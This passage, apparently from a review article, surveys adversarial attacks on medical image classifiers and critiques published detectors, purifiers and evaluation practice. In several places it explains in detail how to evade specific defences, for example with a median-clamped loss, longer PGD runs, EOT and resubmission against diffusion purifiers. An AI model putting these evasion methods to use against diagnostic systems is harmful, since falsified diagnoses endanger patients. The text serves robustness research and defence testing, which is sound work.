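| LID in the loss | 70.9% | 84.0 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 96.6 | 28.6 |
| HFC | 95.8% | 70.8 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

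HFC was the best attack overall, but not against every detector. Adding kernel density to the loss worked better against the kernel density detector, as one would expect from an attacker who knows the detector. This was true both here and on retinal images, where adding kernel density reduced the detector's AUC to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% for HFC.

HFC reduced LID's AUC to 53.6% without using LID, while the attack with LID in its loss left it at 77.1%. The second attack failed because of its loss, so its result doesn't show that LID is hard to evade. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against the random-neuron detector failed for the same reason.

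The SVM failed against all five attacks. It had learned where ordinary attacks put the features, and every attack that tried to control the features put them somewhere else. The neural-network detector resisted the older attacks much better, probably because it checks every layer and most of those attacks controlled only a few. HFC controls every layer. But even a detector that checks every layer gives little protection against an attacker who knows the detector. Carlini and Wagner included a similar detector for CIFAR-10 in their attack's loss function and evaded it completely. The change to the image was about a third larger than they needed without the detector, and still invisible.

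### Images that look too normal

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 4.2% on retinal images, meaning it almost always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender who reversed the ratings would have an AUC of 95.8%. On chest X-rays, where the AUC was 0%, reversing the ratings would separate attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly.

HFC causes this by pulling the features towards the middle of a cluster for as long as the attack runs. In the earlier example with 1,024 Gaussian features, about 90% of clean images have a squared distance between 950 and 1,100. If an ordinary attack produces an image at 5,000 and HFC produces one at 400, a detector that rejects only large distances catches only the first. A detector that rejects everything outside 950 to 1,100 catches both, with the same 10% false alarm rate.

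So HFC as published hides images only from detectors with a one-sided threshold. The attacker's answer is simple, however. If D(x) is the distance and m is its median for clean images, the attacker can replace the distance in the loss with

$$\max(D(x)-m,\; 0)$$

This term pulls an outlying image inwards but drops to zero once the image is as normal as a typical clean one. The attacker can then use the rest of the perturbation budget to change the diagnosis. The new goal is no harder than the old one, because the attacker doesn't have to move the features as far.

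Carlini and Wagner used this kind of limit against a kernel density detector in 2017. They first made an ordinary adversarial image and then adjusted it until its density reached the median of the training images. The detector made this attack harder on handwritten digits, where the average size of the change needed to evade it rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. The attacker did not need the defender's data, because a separate 5% of the training images was enough to estimate the density and evade the detector with the same amount of change.

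On CIFAR-10, ordinary CW images had a higher density than the originals 80% of the time, so low density was not a sign of an attack and the images needed no extra hiding.

Yao and colleagues did not test HFC with a limit of this kind. The limit may be harder to satisfy in dozens of layers at once than in one, especially if the defender also checks whether the layers agree. But the attacker can add a term to the loss for each such check, and medical features are unusually easy to control.

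The same distance measure can still be useful when nobody is trying to evade it. Yao's team pasted artificial lesions into clean images and used the distance in the last layer to detect them, with an AUC of 84.9% to 97.2% on retinal images and 94.4% to 99.7% on X-rays. A hospital could use such a detector to flag damaged files or unfamiliar abnormalities.

### Later detectors

Even after Yao's results, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) repeated the original optimistic conclusion that medical adversarial images are easier to detect than other kinds. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, they tested five detectors on CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Their best detector, a ResNet trained on clean and attacked images, distinguished PGD images from clean ones with 100% accuracy on CT scans and mammograms and 90% on MRI scans.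 The perturbation budget was 0.004, almost the same as Yao's 1/256.

Joel and colleagues trained the detectors on BIM images and tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM, which are closely related attacks. They found that smaller perturbations were harder to detect, but argued that this matters less because a perturbation must reach a certain size to be dangerous. Their argument holds only for attacks that ignore the detector. Yao's images were dangerous at that size and still escaped detection, although the detectors and datasets were different. HFC might not fool Joel's ResNet, which examines the image directly instead of the classifier's hidden layers, but an attacker who had the ResNet could include it in the attack's loss.

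In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska proposed a detector that needs no training (*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*). It adds weak random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the classifier's output. It flags the image if this median change is more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, it detected an average of 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

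Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat Mahalanobis detectors. They cite the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as an advantage of their own method, because they consider a perturbation that survives noise hard to make, but they report no attempt to craft such an attack. Their tests used FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis. They also stopped each iterative attack as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left the images just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back.

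An attacker has no reason to stop there. The classifiers convert a raw score s into an output between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nearly flat at high scores. If the attack stops at a score of 0.5 and noise lowers it to −3, the output drops from 0.62 to 0.05 and the detector flags the image. If the attack continues to a score of 10 and noise lowers that to 5, the output drops only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the image passes. Running PGD for longer may therefore defeat the detector. If not, the attacker can add EOT, which helped Tramèr and colleagues defeat The Odds Are Odd, another detector that relies on noise.

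## How authors test their own medical defences

For most published medical defences, the only evidence of robustness is the designers' own test. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, examined how researchers ran these tests on chest X-rays. They collected 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks or defences from 2018 to 2021 and noted what the researchers had tested in each.

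| Feature of the study | Papers, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Used a single collection of chest X-rays | 16 |
| Distinguished only two diagnoses | 9 |
| Tested a single network architecture | 9 |
| Included an attacker without full knowledge of the model | 5 |
| Ran a potentially strong attack, such as PGD or CW | 14 |
| Tested any defence | 7 |
| Tested a strong defence | 2 |

In the 14 papers with strong attacks, the attacks ran for very few steps and with small perturbation budgets. The audit doesn't list AutoAttack for any of the papers, though AutoAttack only came out in 2020.

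Nine of the papers tested no defence. Using a weak attack did little harm to their findings, because even weak attacks fool undefended networks. It matters much more in the other seven papers, where a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Two of the seven defences were strong, and both were forms of adversarial training. The other five included Xue and Peng's embedded denoiser and what appears to be Li and Zhu's single-Gaussian detector, and Levy's team later broke both.

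Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that tests with only two diagnoses overstate robustness, because networks with many labels are easier to attack. The evidence is mixed. In Ma's experiments on chest X-rays, PGD attacks succeeded over 99% of the time with two, three or four labels, but vulnerability seemed to fall slightly as the number of labels rose.

### When one X-ray shows several diseases

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own on seven undefended networks, using three public collections of X-rays and 18 possible findings. Six of the networks shared an architecture but were trained on different data. The team ran PGD for 25 steps with a budget of 1/255.

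A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, whereas a photograph in a standard test set usually has one correct label. Ghamizi's team therefore measured top-k accuracy, which compares the k most likely true labels with the network's k most likely predictions. Suppose a patient has an infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), atelectasis (a partly deflated lung) and fluid around the lung. If the attacked network ranks atelectasis, infiltration and pneumothorax highest, two of its three predictions are right, so its top-3 accuracy on this image is 67%.

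The choice of k changed which network looked most robust on images from the NIH collection, the most widely used of the three.

| Training data | Top-1 accuracy under attack | Top-3 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| All three combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |

Top-3 accuracy is also flawed, because many patients have only one disease and the formula then fills the other two places on the true list with diseases they don't have.

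Ghamizi's team concluded from these results that earlier studies were wrong to report a 100% success rate for PGD on chest X-rays. But their own attack shows signs of weakness. Top-1 accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when they raised the perturbation budget, although a larger budget should not make an attack less effective. They suspected that 25 steps were too few. Transfer attacks also beat the white-box attack on the network trained on all three collections. The white-box attack left 4.8% top-1 accuracy, while adversarial images computed on any of the five other networks left only 2.3% to 2.5%.

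In a later experiment in the same paper, a targeted version of PGD reduced the NIH network's top-1 accuracy to 2.7%. If the budget was the same, the untargeted attacker could also have used every image that fooled the network in this test, so the 13.8% estimate was too high.

The targeted attack was part of a new measure of harm. Counting label flips treats all wrong diagnoses alike, but some are more plausible than others. Infiltration and atelectasis often occur together, so a network that confuses them may still point the doctor in roughly the right direction. Infiltration and pneumothorax rarely do. Ghamizi's team scored each attacked image with

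$$\text{RISK} = \sum_i p_i\,C_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to disease i after the attack, and Cᵢ is high if disease i rarely occurs together with the network's original diagnosis.

Suppose the original diagnosis is infiltration, with C equal to 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax. One attack makes the network predict atelectasis with 80% probability and pneumothorax with 10%, which gives a risk of 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. Another attack reverses the two probabilities, which gives a risk of 0.01 + 0.72 = 0.73, although both attacks count as one label flip.

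However, the measure misses one of the most dangerous errors, which is classifying a sick patient as healthy. If an attack pushes the probability of every disease close to zero, the measured risk is also close to zero. Rarity is also only a rough proxy for harm, since two diseases can often occur together and still need different treatment. Label flips remain the right measure for some threats. For example, if an insurer pays for surgery only after a particular diagnosis, only that label matters.

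### Three defence papers from 2025 and 2026

Testing is still uneven in recent papers. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, tested defences for a skin-lesion classifier, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner broke this method in 2017 with the CW attack. Distillation makes the network's raw scores very large, which masks the gradient of the usual loss but not that of the CW loss.

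Gerhart and Iyangar report that distillation cut the success rate of attacks by 38% and adversarial training by 58%. A combination of adversarial training, JPEG compression, median filtering and denoising blocked 72% of adversarial images. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper gives no budgets or step counts for the attacks. Its methods section describes only Nightshade, a tool that poisons training images, which is a different threat from altering a patient's image after training. Gerhart and Iyangar describe no attempt to get around the compression and filtering, for example with BPDA. They acknowledge that distillation is not enough against strong white-box attacks.

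Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026) ran many more tests in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*. Their defence, Robust-MAIL, protects a network that learns from several types of medical image. It combines adversarial training with random filters, which replace some of the learned ones, and random noise in the parts of the network that control which features are emphasised. The network draws new random values after the attacker has computed a perturbation, so a perturbation that worked against the old values may fail.

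EOT is the standard way to attack such a defence, but Dhar and colleagues do not mention it. They ran PGD, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum on the defended network, but used AutoAttack and Square Attack only as transfer attacks from a ResNet-101. On skin lesions, Robust-MAIL kept 65.6% accuracy against PGD, 78.6% against AutoAttack and 80.7% against Square Attack. AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so running it directly on the defended network would probably have lowered accuracy further than PGD did. Square Attack needs only a network's outputs, so the team could have run it on the defended network too, without a substitute.

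The printed settings would also weaken PGD, unless they contain a misprint. The step size, 10/255, is larger than the budget, 4/255. If a pixel is three grey levels darker than the original, a step upwards makes it seven levels brighter than the original, and clipping brings it back to four. An upward step from anywhere else in the permitted range ends at the same value. Each step therefore overwrites the one before, and the attack can't build up small corrections. Dhar's team also tried up to 100 steps, but the extra steps would help little at this budget.

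Another of their experiments suggests that the defence relies heavily on randomness. Without the random components, accuracy under PGD was 0% on skin lesions and 2.6% on X-rays for tuberculosis, compared with 65.6% and 90.5% for the full defence. If the network without these components still had adversarial training, nearly all the measured robustness came from randomness, and EOT might remove much of it. Several of the six rival defences in the comparison also used randomness, so EOT could change their ranking too.

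*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a defence that is easier to test. It combines adversarial training with training on altered copies of each image, such as copies with higher contrast, so that the network would also cope with differences between scanners. The trained network has no random or non-differentiable step, so plain PGD should get a useful gradient, and an adaptive attack would look much like a strong standard attack.

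The team tested it only with 20-step PGD, however, and gave the budgets without stating their scale or how they measured the size of a change. The mammogram results are suspicious because even the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until the budget was more than 30 times the one used in adversarial training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images, here 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, are harder to attack. But in Yao's experiments on brain CT scans, halving the resolution made the network harder to fool. On the mammograms, PGD may instead have needed more steps or a better step size. The team plans to test more types of attack.

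### Medical Aegis

Yao, He and Zhou (2021) ran one of the most ambitious self-tests. They had already broken other researchers' detectors and helped to develop the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC). In *Medical Aegis*, they proposed a two-part defence, which they called the first to deal successfully with strong adaptive attacks on medical images.

The first part, the Cushion, compresses each image with JPEG before it reaches the classifier. Yao and colleagues knew that BPDA defeats JPEG as a defence on its own. They used JPEG to limit how far an attacker can move the features inside the network. To measure this, they repeated their earlier stress test on retinal images with a budget of 4/256, using BPDA where JPEG was present. The table shows how the average activity in each layer changed under an attack designed to raise it.

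| Layer of ResNet-50 | No JPEG | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +7% | +0.3% | −0.5% |
| 4th | +32% | +14% | +5% |
| 10th | +73% | +26% | +6% |
| 15th | +210% | +92% | +30% |
| Second to last | +481% | +199% | +54% |

Attackers can move features in the early layers much less than in the later ones, and compression reduces the movement in every layer. The attack's limits may explain part of that reduction, because BPDA's gradients are only approximate and a longer run might have moved the features further.

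The second part, the Shield, is a detector that examines features from both early and late layers. There is a separate Shield for each diagnosis. If the classifier labels an X-ray "healthy", the healthy Shield gives it a score S, and a high score means that the image looks like a real healthy X-ray. Training uses clean images x from that class and attacked images x̂ from other classes, and adjusts the Shield to raise

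$$\log \sigma(S(x)) + \log\left(1-\sigma(S(\hat{x}))\right)$$

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The Shield learns to give healthy X-rays high scores and disguised pneumonia X-rays low ones. At every training step, PGD computes new attacked images that get the highest score it can find against the current Shield. This is adversarial training applied to a detector. The budget grew from 1/256 to 16/256 during training.

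For the final test, the designers used several adaptive attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/256 and 100 steps. One matched the features of a natural image, another used HFC, and a white-box attack included the Shield's score in its loss. They repeated the white-box attack with a step size that shrank after the halfway point. All the attacks used BPDA when the Cushion was present. These are the AUCs with ResNet-50, with an ordinary CW attack for comparison.

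| Attack | Retina, Shield alone | Retina, both parts | X-ray, Shield alone | X-ray, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 97.6 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 |
| HFC | 97.7 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
| White-box | 90.6 | 99.1 | 90.2 | 100 |
| White-box, shrinking steps | 92.5 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 100 |
| CW, ignoring the defence | 97.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 100 |

The full defence never fell below 98.7% against the white-box attack, here or with a second architecture.

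There is a problem in the printed formula for the white-box attack. The attack minimises

$$J = S + J_{cw}, \qquad J_{cw} = \max(l_c - l_{other},\, -\kappa)$$

where l_c is the classifier's raw score for the attacker's chosen diagnosis, l_other is its highest score for any other diagnosis, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. Minimising S makes the image look more suspicious to the Shield, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Elsewhere the designers give the attack's loss as −S, which has the right sign. The second term has the same problem, because minimising it pushes the image away from the chosen diagnosis.

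The results suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula. The designers also trained Shields on single layers of the other architecture, VGG-16. When a Shield used only one of the two deeper layers, its AUC under the white-box attack fell to 36.2% or 41.9%. An attack with the wrong sign would have pushed the AUC towards 100%, but the Shield usually scored these attacked images as more normal than clean ones. With only the earliest of the four layers, the AUC stayed at 99.9%, so the defence depends mostly on traces that attacks leave in early layers.

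More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that an ordinary CW attack reduced the full defence's AUC on retinal images to 92.3%, well below the white-box figure. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because CW limited the overall size of the change and the white-box attack limited the change to each pixel. Still, an attack that targets a detector should fool it more often than one that doesn't. The designers guess that the Shield may have overfitted to adaptive attacks.

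Perturbation size is another possible explanation. Training ended with the largest budget, and all the adaptive tests used that budget. PGD tends to use the whole budget, and large changes leave large traces. CW searches for small changes, which the Shield may be worse at detecting. A white-box attack with a budget of 1/256 or 2/256 would test this. Budgets that small are often enough to change a medical diagnosis.

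The white-box loss also adds two terms without adjusting their relative weight, which is a common reason that attacks on detectors fail. Medical Aegis could prove less robust than reported against an attack with a better loss, as did the defence with one detector per class that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a purifier for photographs called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the incoming image x:

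$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

Here z is random noise on every pixel, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier takes the result as input. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise grows. But too much noise erases the content of the image, so DiffPure adds only an intermediate amount.

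Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied this method to images of lymph node tissue, where the classifier detects whether the centre of the image contains cancer. They trained a diffusion model on about 30,000 samples and used only 40 denoising steps to save time. With common settings for diffusion models, the noise added over 40 steps changes a typical pixel by about 18 grey levels, while the attack changes it by at most two. They tested four systems on 1,000 images.

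| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Random noise without denoising | 66% | 58% |
| Adversarial training, with a different architecture | 70% | 57% |
| Diffusion purification | Close to 87% | 75% |

Ankile and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, with full knowledge of the defence. However, the loss they print includes only the classifier, not the purifier, and they don't mention computing gradients through the diffusion model or averaging over its random noise. The 75% is therefore probably the accuracy against a static attacker who computed perturbations for the classifier alone.

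They also noticed that purification destroyed some tissue detail. An image in this dataset counts as cancerous if its central square contains at least one pixel of tumour, so a small change by the purifier can matter.

An attacker who also targets the purifier must compute the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which normally requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Nie's team avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack used gradients computed this way.

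Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a way to approximate the gradient that worked much better than the adjoint method. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can build a shortened copy of the purifier, compute an ordinary gradient through it and use the resulting perturbation on the full purifier. Under PGD with EOT at a budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8%.

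Lee and Kim also compared several attacks on DiffPure and two related purifiers, ADP and GDMP. These are the accuracies that remained on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT and better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | Not listed | 24.1% |

BPDA was the weakest attack here, although many designers of purifiers had treated it as the strongest. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because BPDA's simplest stand-in, the identity function, is close to what JPEG compression does, whereas a diffusion purifier redraws parts of even a clean image. BPDA was therefore a sensible way to test the Cushion in Medical Aegis, but it is poorly suited to diffusion models.

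Researchers have since traced much of the remaining robustness to the purifiers' randomness. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the attacker also knew the random numbers that the purifier would draw, and the purifiers then showed little ability to remove adversarial perturbations. Their randomness had mainly kept the attacker from finding the right direction for the attack. No real attacker would know these numbers in advance, but the result matters because EOT can partly make up for not knowing them.

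Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code of every earlier implementation they examined. Some were very small. For example, a widely used library rounded the times of the denoising steps, so code that ignored the rounding could run the diffusion model at slightly different times when computing the gradient. Other tests averaged over too few random draws, or left out part of the path from the image to the loss. These errors make a defence look better and can't be detected from the final accuracy. After Kassis and colleagues fixed them, standard AutoAttack did much better than earlier tests had suggested.

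They also objected to judging an attack by a single run of the purifier, as most earlier studies had done. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had raised the same point in *DiffHammer*, since an attacker who fails may be able to submit the image again. If an image fools the system in 20% of runs, a single test will usually count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer.

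When Kassis's team counted an attack as successful if any of several runs gave a wrong answer, accuracy dropped below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%, because repeated runs also expose the purifier's ordinary mistakes. If the system misreads an unaltered image in 5% of runs, there is a 40% chance that it will misread the image at least once in ten runs. The lower figure applies where an attacker can keep resubmitting an image, while the average error rate is more relevant if the hospital analyses each image once.

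As a partial remedy, Kassis's team proposed purifying several copies of the image and taking a majority vote. With eleven copies, an adversarial image that succeeds in 20% of single runs would win the vote only about 1% of the time. One that succeeds in 60% would win about 75% of the time, so voting removes lucky successes but leaves the more reliable attacks. In the team's tests, voting preserved some robustness against attacks that limit the size of the change to the image.

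They then broke the voting version too, reducing its accuracy to about 0% with smooth perturbations that spread across neighbouring pixels. Denoising removes these less easily than fine, pixel-by-pixel ones. The attack limits how different the image looks, according to a model of visual similarity, but sets no fixed limit per pixel, so its threat model differs from the one in which DiffPure's designers claimed robustness. *TARO* (2026), which introduces a newer purifier, confirms that the smooth attack reduces two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new purifier did substantially better in its designers' own test.

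These numbers don't carry over directly to tissue images. Ankile's perturbation limit was a quarter of the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, so more of the robustness might survive. But *DiffAttack* (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that purifiers with a short noising process are especially vulnerable, because the attacker can compute their gradients more easily, and Ankile's team deliberately chose a short one. The purifier uses only 40 denoising steps, so another team could run PGD with EOT through the whole system with a moderate amount of compute.

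## Theoretical reasons why defences fail

Each broken defence had its own weak point, but so many have failed that carelessness is unlikely to be the only cause. Several general arguments help explain the pattern, though none proves that every defence must fail. There is also little evidence that medical networks are especially fragile.

### The attacker moves second

A designer builds a defence, and the attacker then looks for images that defeat it. Suppose the designer can choose between two defences and the attacker between two attacks, with these error rates.

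| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10% | 90% |
| Defence B | 90% | 10% |

If the attacker had to commit first, the designer could pick the defence that suits the attack and keep the error rate at 10%. In practice the designer commits first, and the error rate is 90% whichever defence they choose. Moving second is never a disadvantage:

$$\max_a \min_f \text{Err}(f,a) \;\le\; \min_f \max_a \text{Err}(f,a)$$

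Here f is the defence and a is the attack. The left side is the error rate when the attacker commits first (10% in the example), and the right side is the rate when the designer commits first (90%).

With real images, the attacker can choose a different change for each one, so the maximum moves inside the average. If d measures the size of a change, the designer has to solve

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x})\ne y\}\right]$$

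where the last term is 1 if the system misclassifies the altered image x̂ and 0 otherwise, and f includes any purifier in front of the classifier. Adversarial training approximates this problem by using the loss in place of the error count. Most other defences have no counterpart to the inner maximum.

A test with k fixed attacks replaces the maximum over all permitted images with a maximum over k of them:

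$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le k} \mathbb{1}\{f(a_i(x))\ne y\}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x})\ne y\}\right]$$

The k images tested are all permitted, so the measured error can't exceed the true worst-case error, and measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Adding attacks can lower the bound but doesn't show how far it is from the true value. If each of an image's 150,528 values can change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ permitted images, a number with nearly 72,000 digits. A PGD attack with 100 steps tries about a hundred of them.

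A static test also reverses the order in which the attacker and defender act. The attacks exist before the defence, so the designer can adjust the defence until it does well against them. The result is then closer to the 10% in the example than to the 90%.

This argument shows why a defence needs an adaptive test, but not why it should fail one. If a third defence had an error rate of 10% against both attacks, it wouldn't matter whether the designer or the attacker moved first. Randomness can also help the designer. Tossing a coin between defences A and B after the attacker has chosen an attack gives an average error rate of 50% against either attack. But a real attacker has more than two options, and can use EOT to search for a single image that defeats both defences.

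### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier equally robust at ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to be practical. The result closely links detection to classification, whereas researchers had turned to detectors partly because rejecting an altered image seemed easier than classifying it correctly.

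A detector is robust on an image if the system accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Suppose this holds for a pneumonia X-ray with ε set to 8 grey levels, and an attacker changes the X-ray by at most 4 grey levels. The new classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on the altered X-ray. If it accepts the image, use its label.
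2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 grey levels of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search in step 2 always succeeds here, because the detector accepts the original X-ray, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. The search may find another image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector must have labelled it "pneumonia" too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

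Conversely, a classifier that is robust at 4 levels can be turned into a detector that is robust at 8 levels by rejecting every image that has a differently classified neighbour within 4 levels. If this detector accepted a wrongly labelled image 8 levels from the original, the image halfway between them would have the same wrong label. But the halfway image is only 4 levels from the original, where the classifier is correct by assumption.

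Tramèr used the result to check published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least

$$1 - (\text{clean images rejected} + \text{attacked images missed} + \text{clean images misclassified})$$

with each term as a share of the images. One detector for CIFAR-10 rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones, and its classifier misread 5% of clean images. That makes at least 56%, for changes with a total size of up to 4 over the whole image. If the claim were true, the slow classifier would have a robust accuracy of 56% at size 2, where the best known classifier managed 10%.

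Of 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. These are five of the 14.

| Detector | Images | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| The example above | CIFAR-10 | At least 56% | 10% |
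| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence about all attacks. Yao's team later evaded the methods in the first three rows, among others, on medical images. The Odds Are Odd passed the check, but an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero, so a plausible claim can still be wrong.

The check is less useful for medical detectors. Many papers report only an AUC, which gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. Yao et al. did publish detection rates. On chest X-rays, at a budget of 1/256, the kernel density detector detected every ordinary PGD image and rejected 10% of clean images. If the classifier misread 5% of clean X-rays, the implied robust accuracy would be 85% at a budget of half a grey level.

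That isn't suspiciously high. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) reported that an adversarially trained network correctly classified 82% of attacked chest X-rays at a budget of 10, apparently in grey levels. The check would therefore not have flagged the kernel density detector, but Yao's feature-matching attack halved the detector's detection rate.

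Despite the proof, a good detector could still exist even if nobody can build a fast classifier of the same quality, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr concludes only that a designer with an implausible result has either made a major breakthrough in classification or made a mistake. A mistake is more likely if robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power, and there is some evidence that they are. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but does much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector does, so it would be surprising if extra computing time alone made it so much better than fast classifiers.

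Detection also has an advantage over classification, because it can cover twice the perturbation budget. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. The proof covers any ordinary measure of distance between images, but not the usual measure for stickers and patches, for which the step "4 + 4 = 8" fails. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar proof is possible for defences that rely on randomness.

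### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Acting after the defender gives the attacker an advantage, but doesn't explain why so many adversarial images exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that tiny changes to the image can reverse.

In their definition, a feature f(x) is any number computed from the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be +1 for "diseased" and −1 for "healthy". A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change δ:

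$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

For example, the size of a visible haemorrhage might have an average agreement of 0.8, which an attacker can lower by only 0.1. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.6, which the attacker can lower by 1.5, to −0.9, so that it points to the wrong diagnosis. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on clean images.

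To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a tiny change to each training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog so that the network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

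They chose each new label at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as labelling all dogs "cat", in the other. A network that learned the visible shapes in the second version would classify every real dog as a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
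|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

If networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on fragile but informative patterns, repairing flaws in a network's design will not remove the vulnerability. Detecting altered images is also harder than it seems, because they contain some of the same evidence as a real image of the other class. This fits Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not in fact intrinsic. Reliance on fragile patterns may also explain why adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean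 images somewhat, since it discourages the network from using those patterns.

Other researchers repeated and questioned the experiment within months. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label version, so some visible information had leaked in. Goh compared this with an overall accuracy of 88%, but that figure seems to be for Restricted ImageNet. The correct figure is 63.3%, so the leak could matter more than Goh's comparison suggests. On the fixed-rule version, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage cannot explain the original experiment's result on that version.

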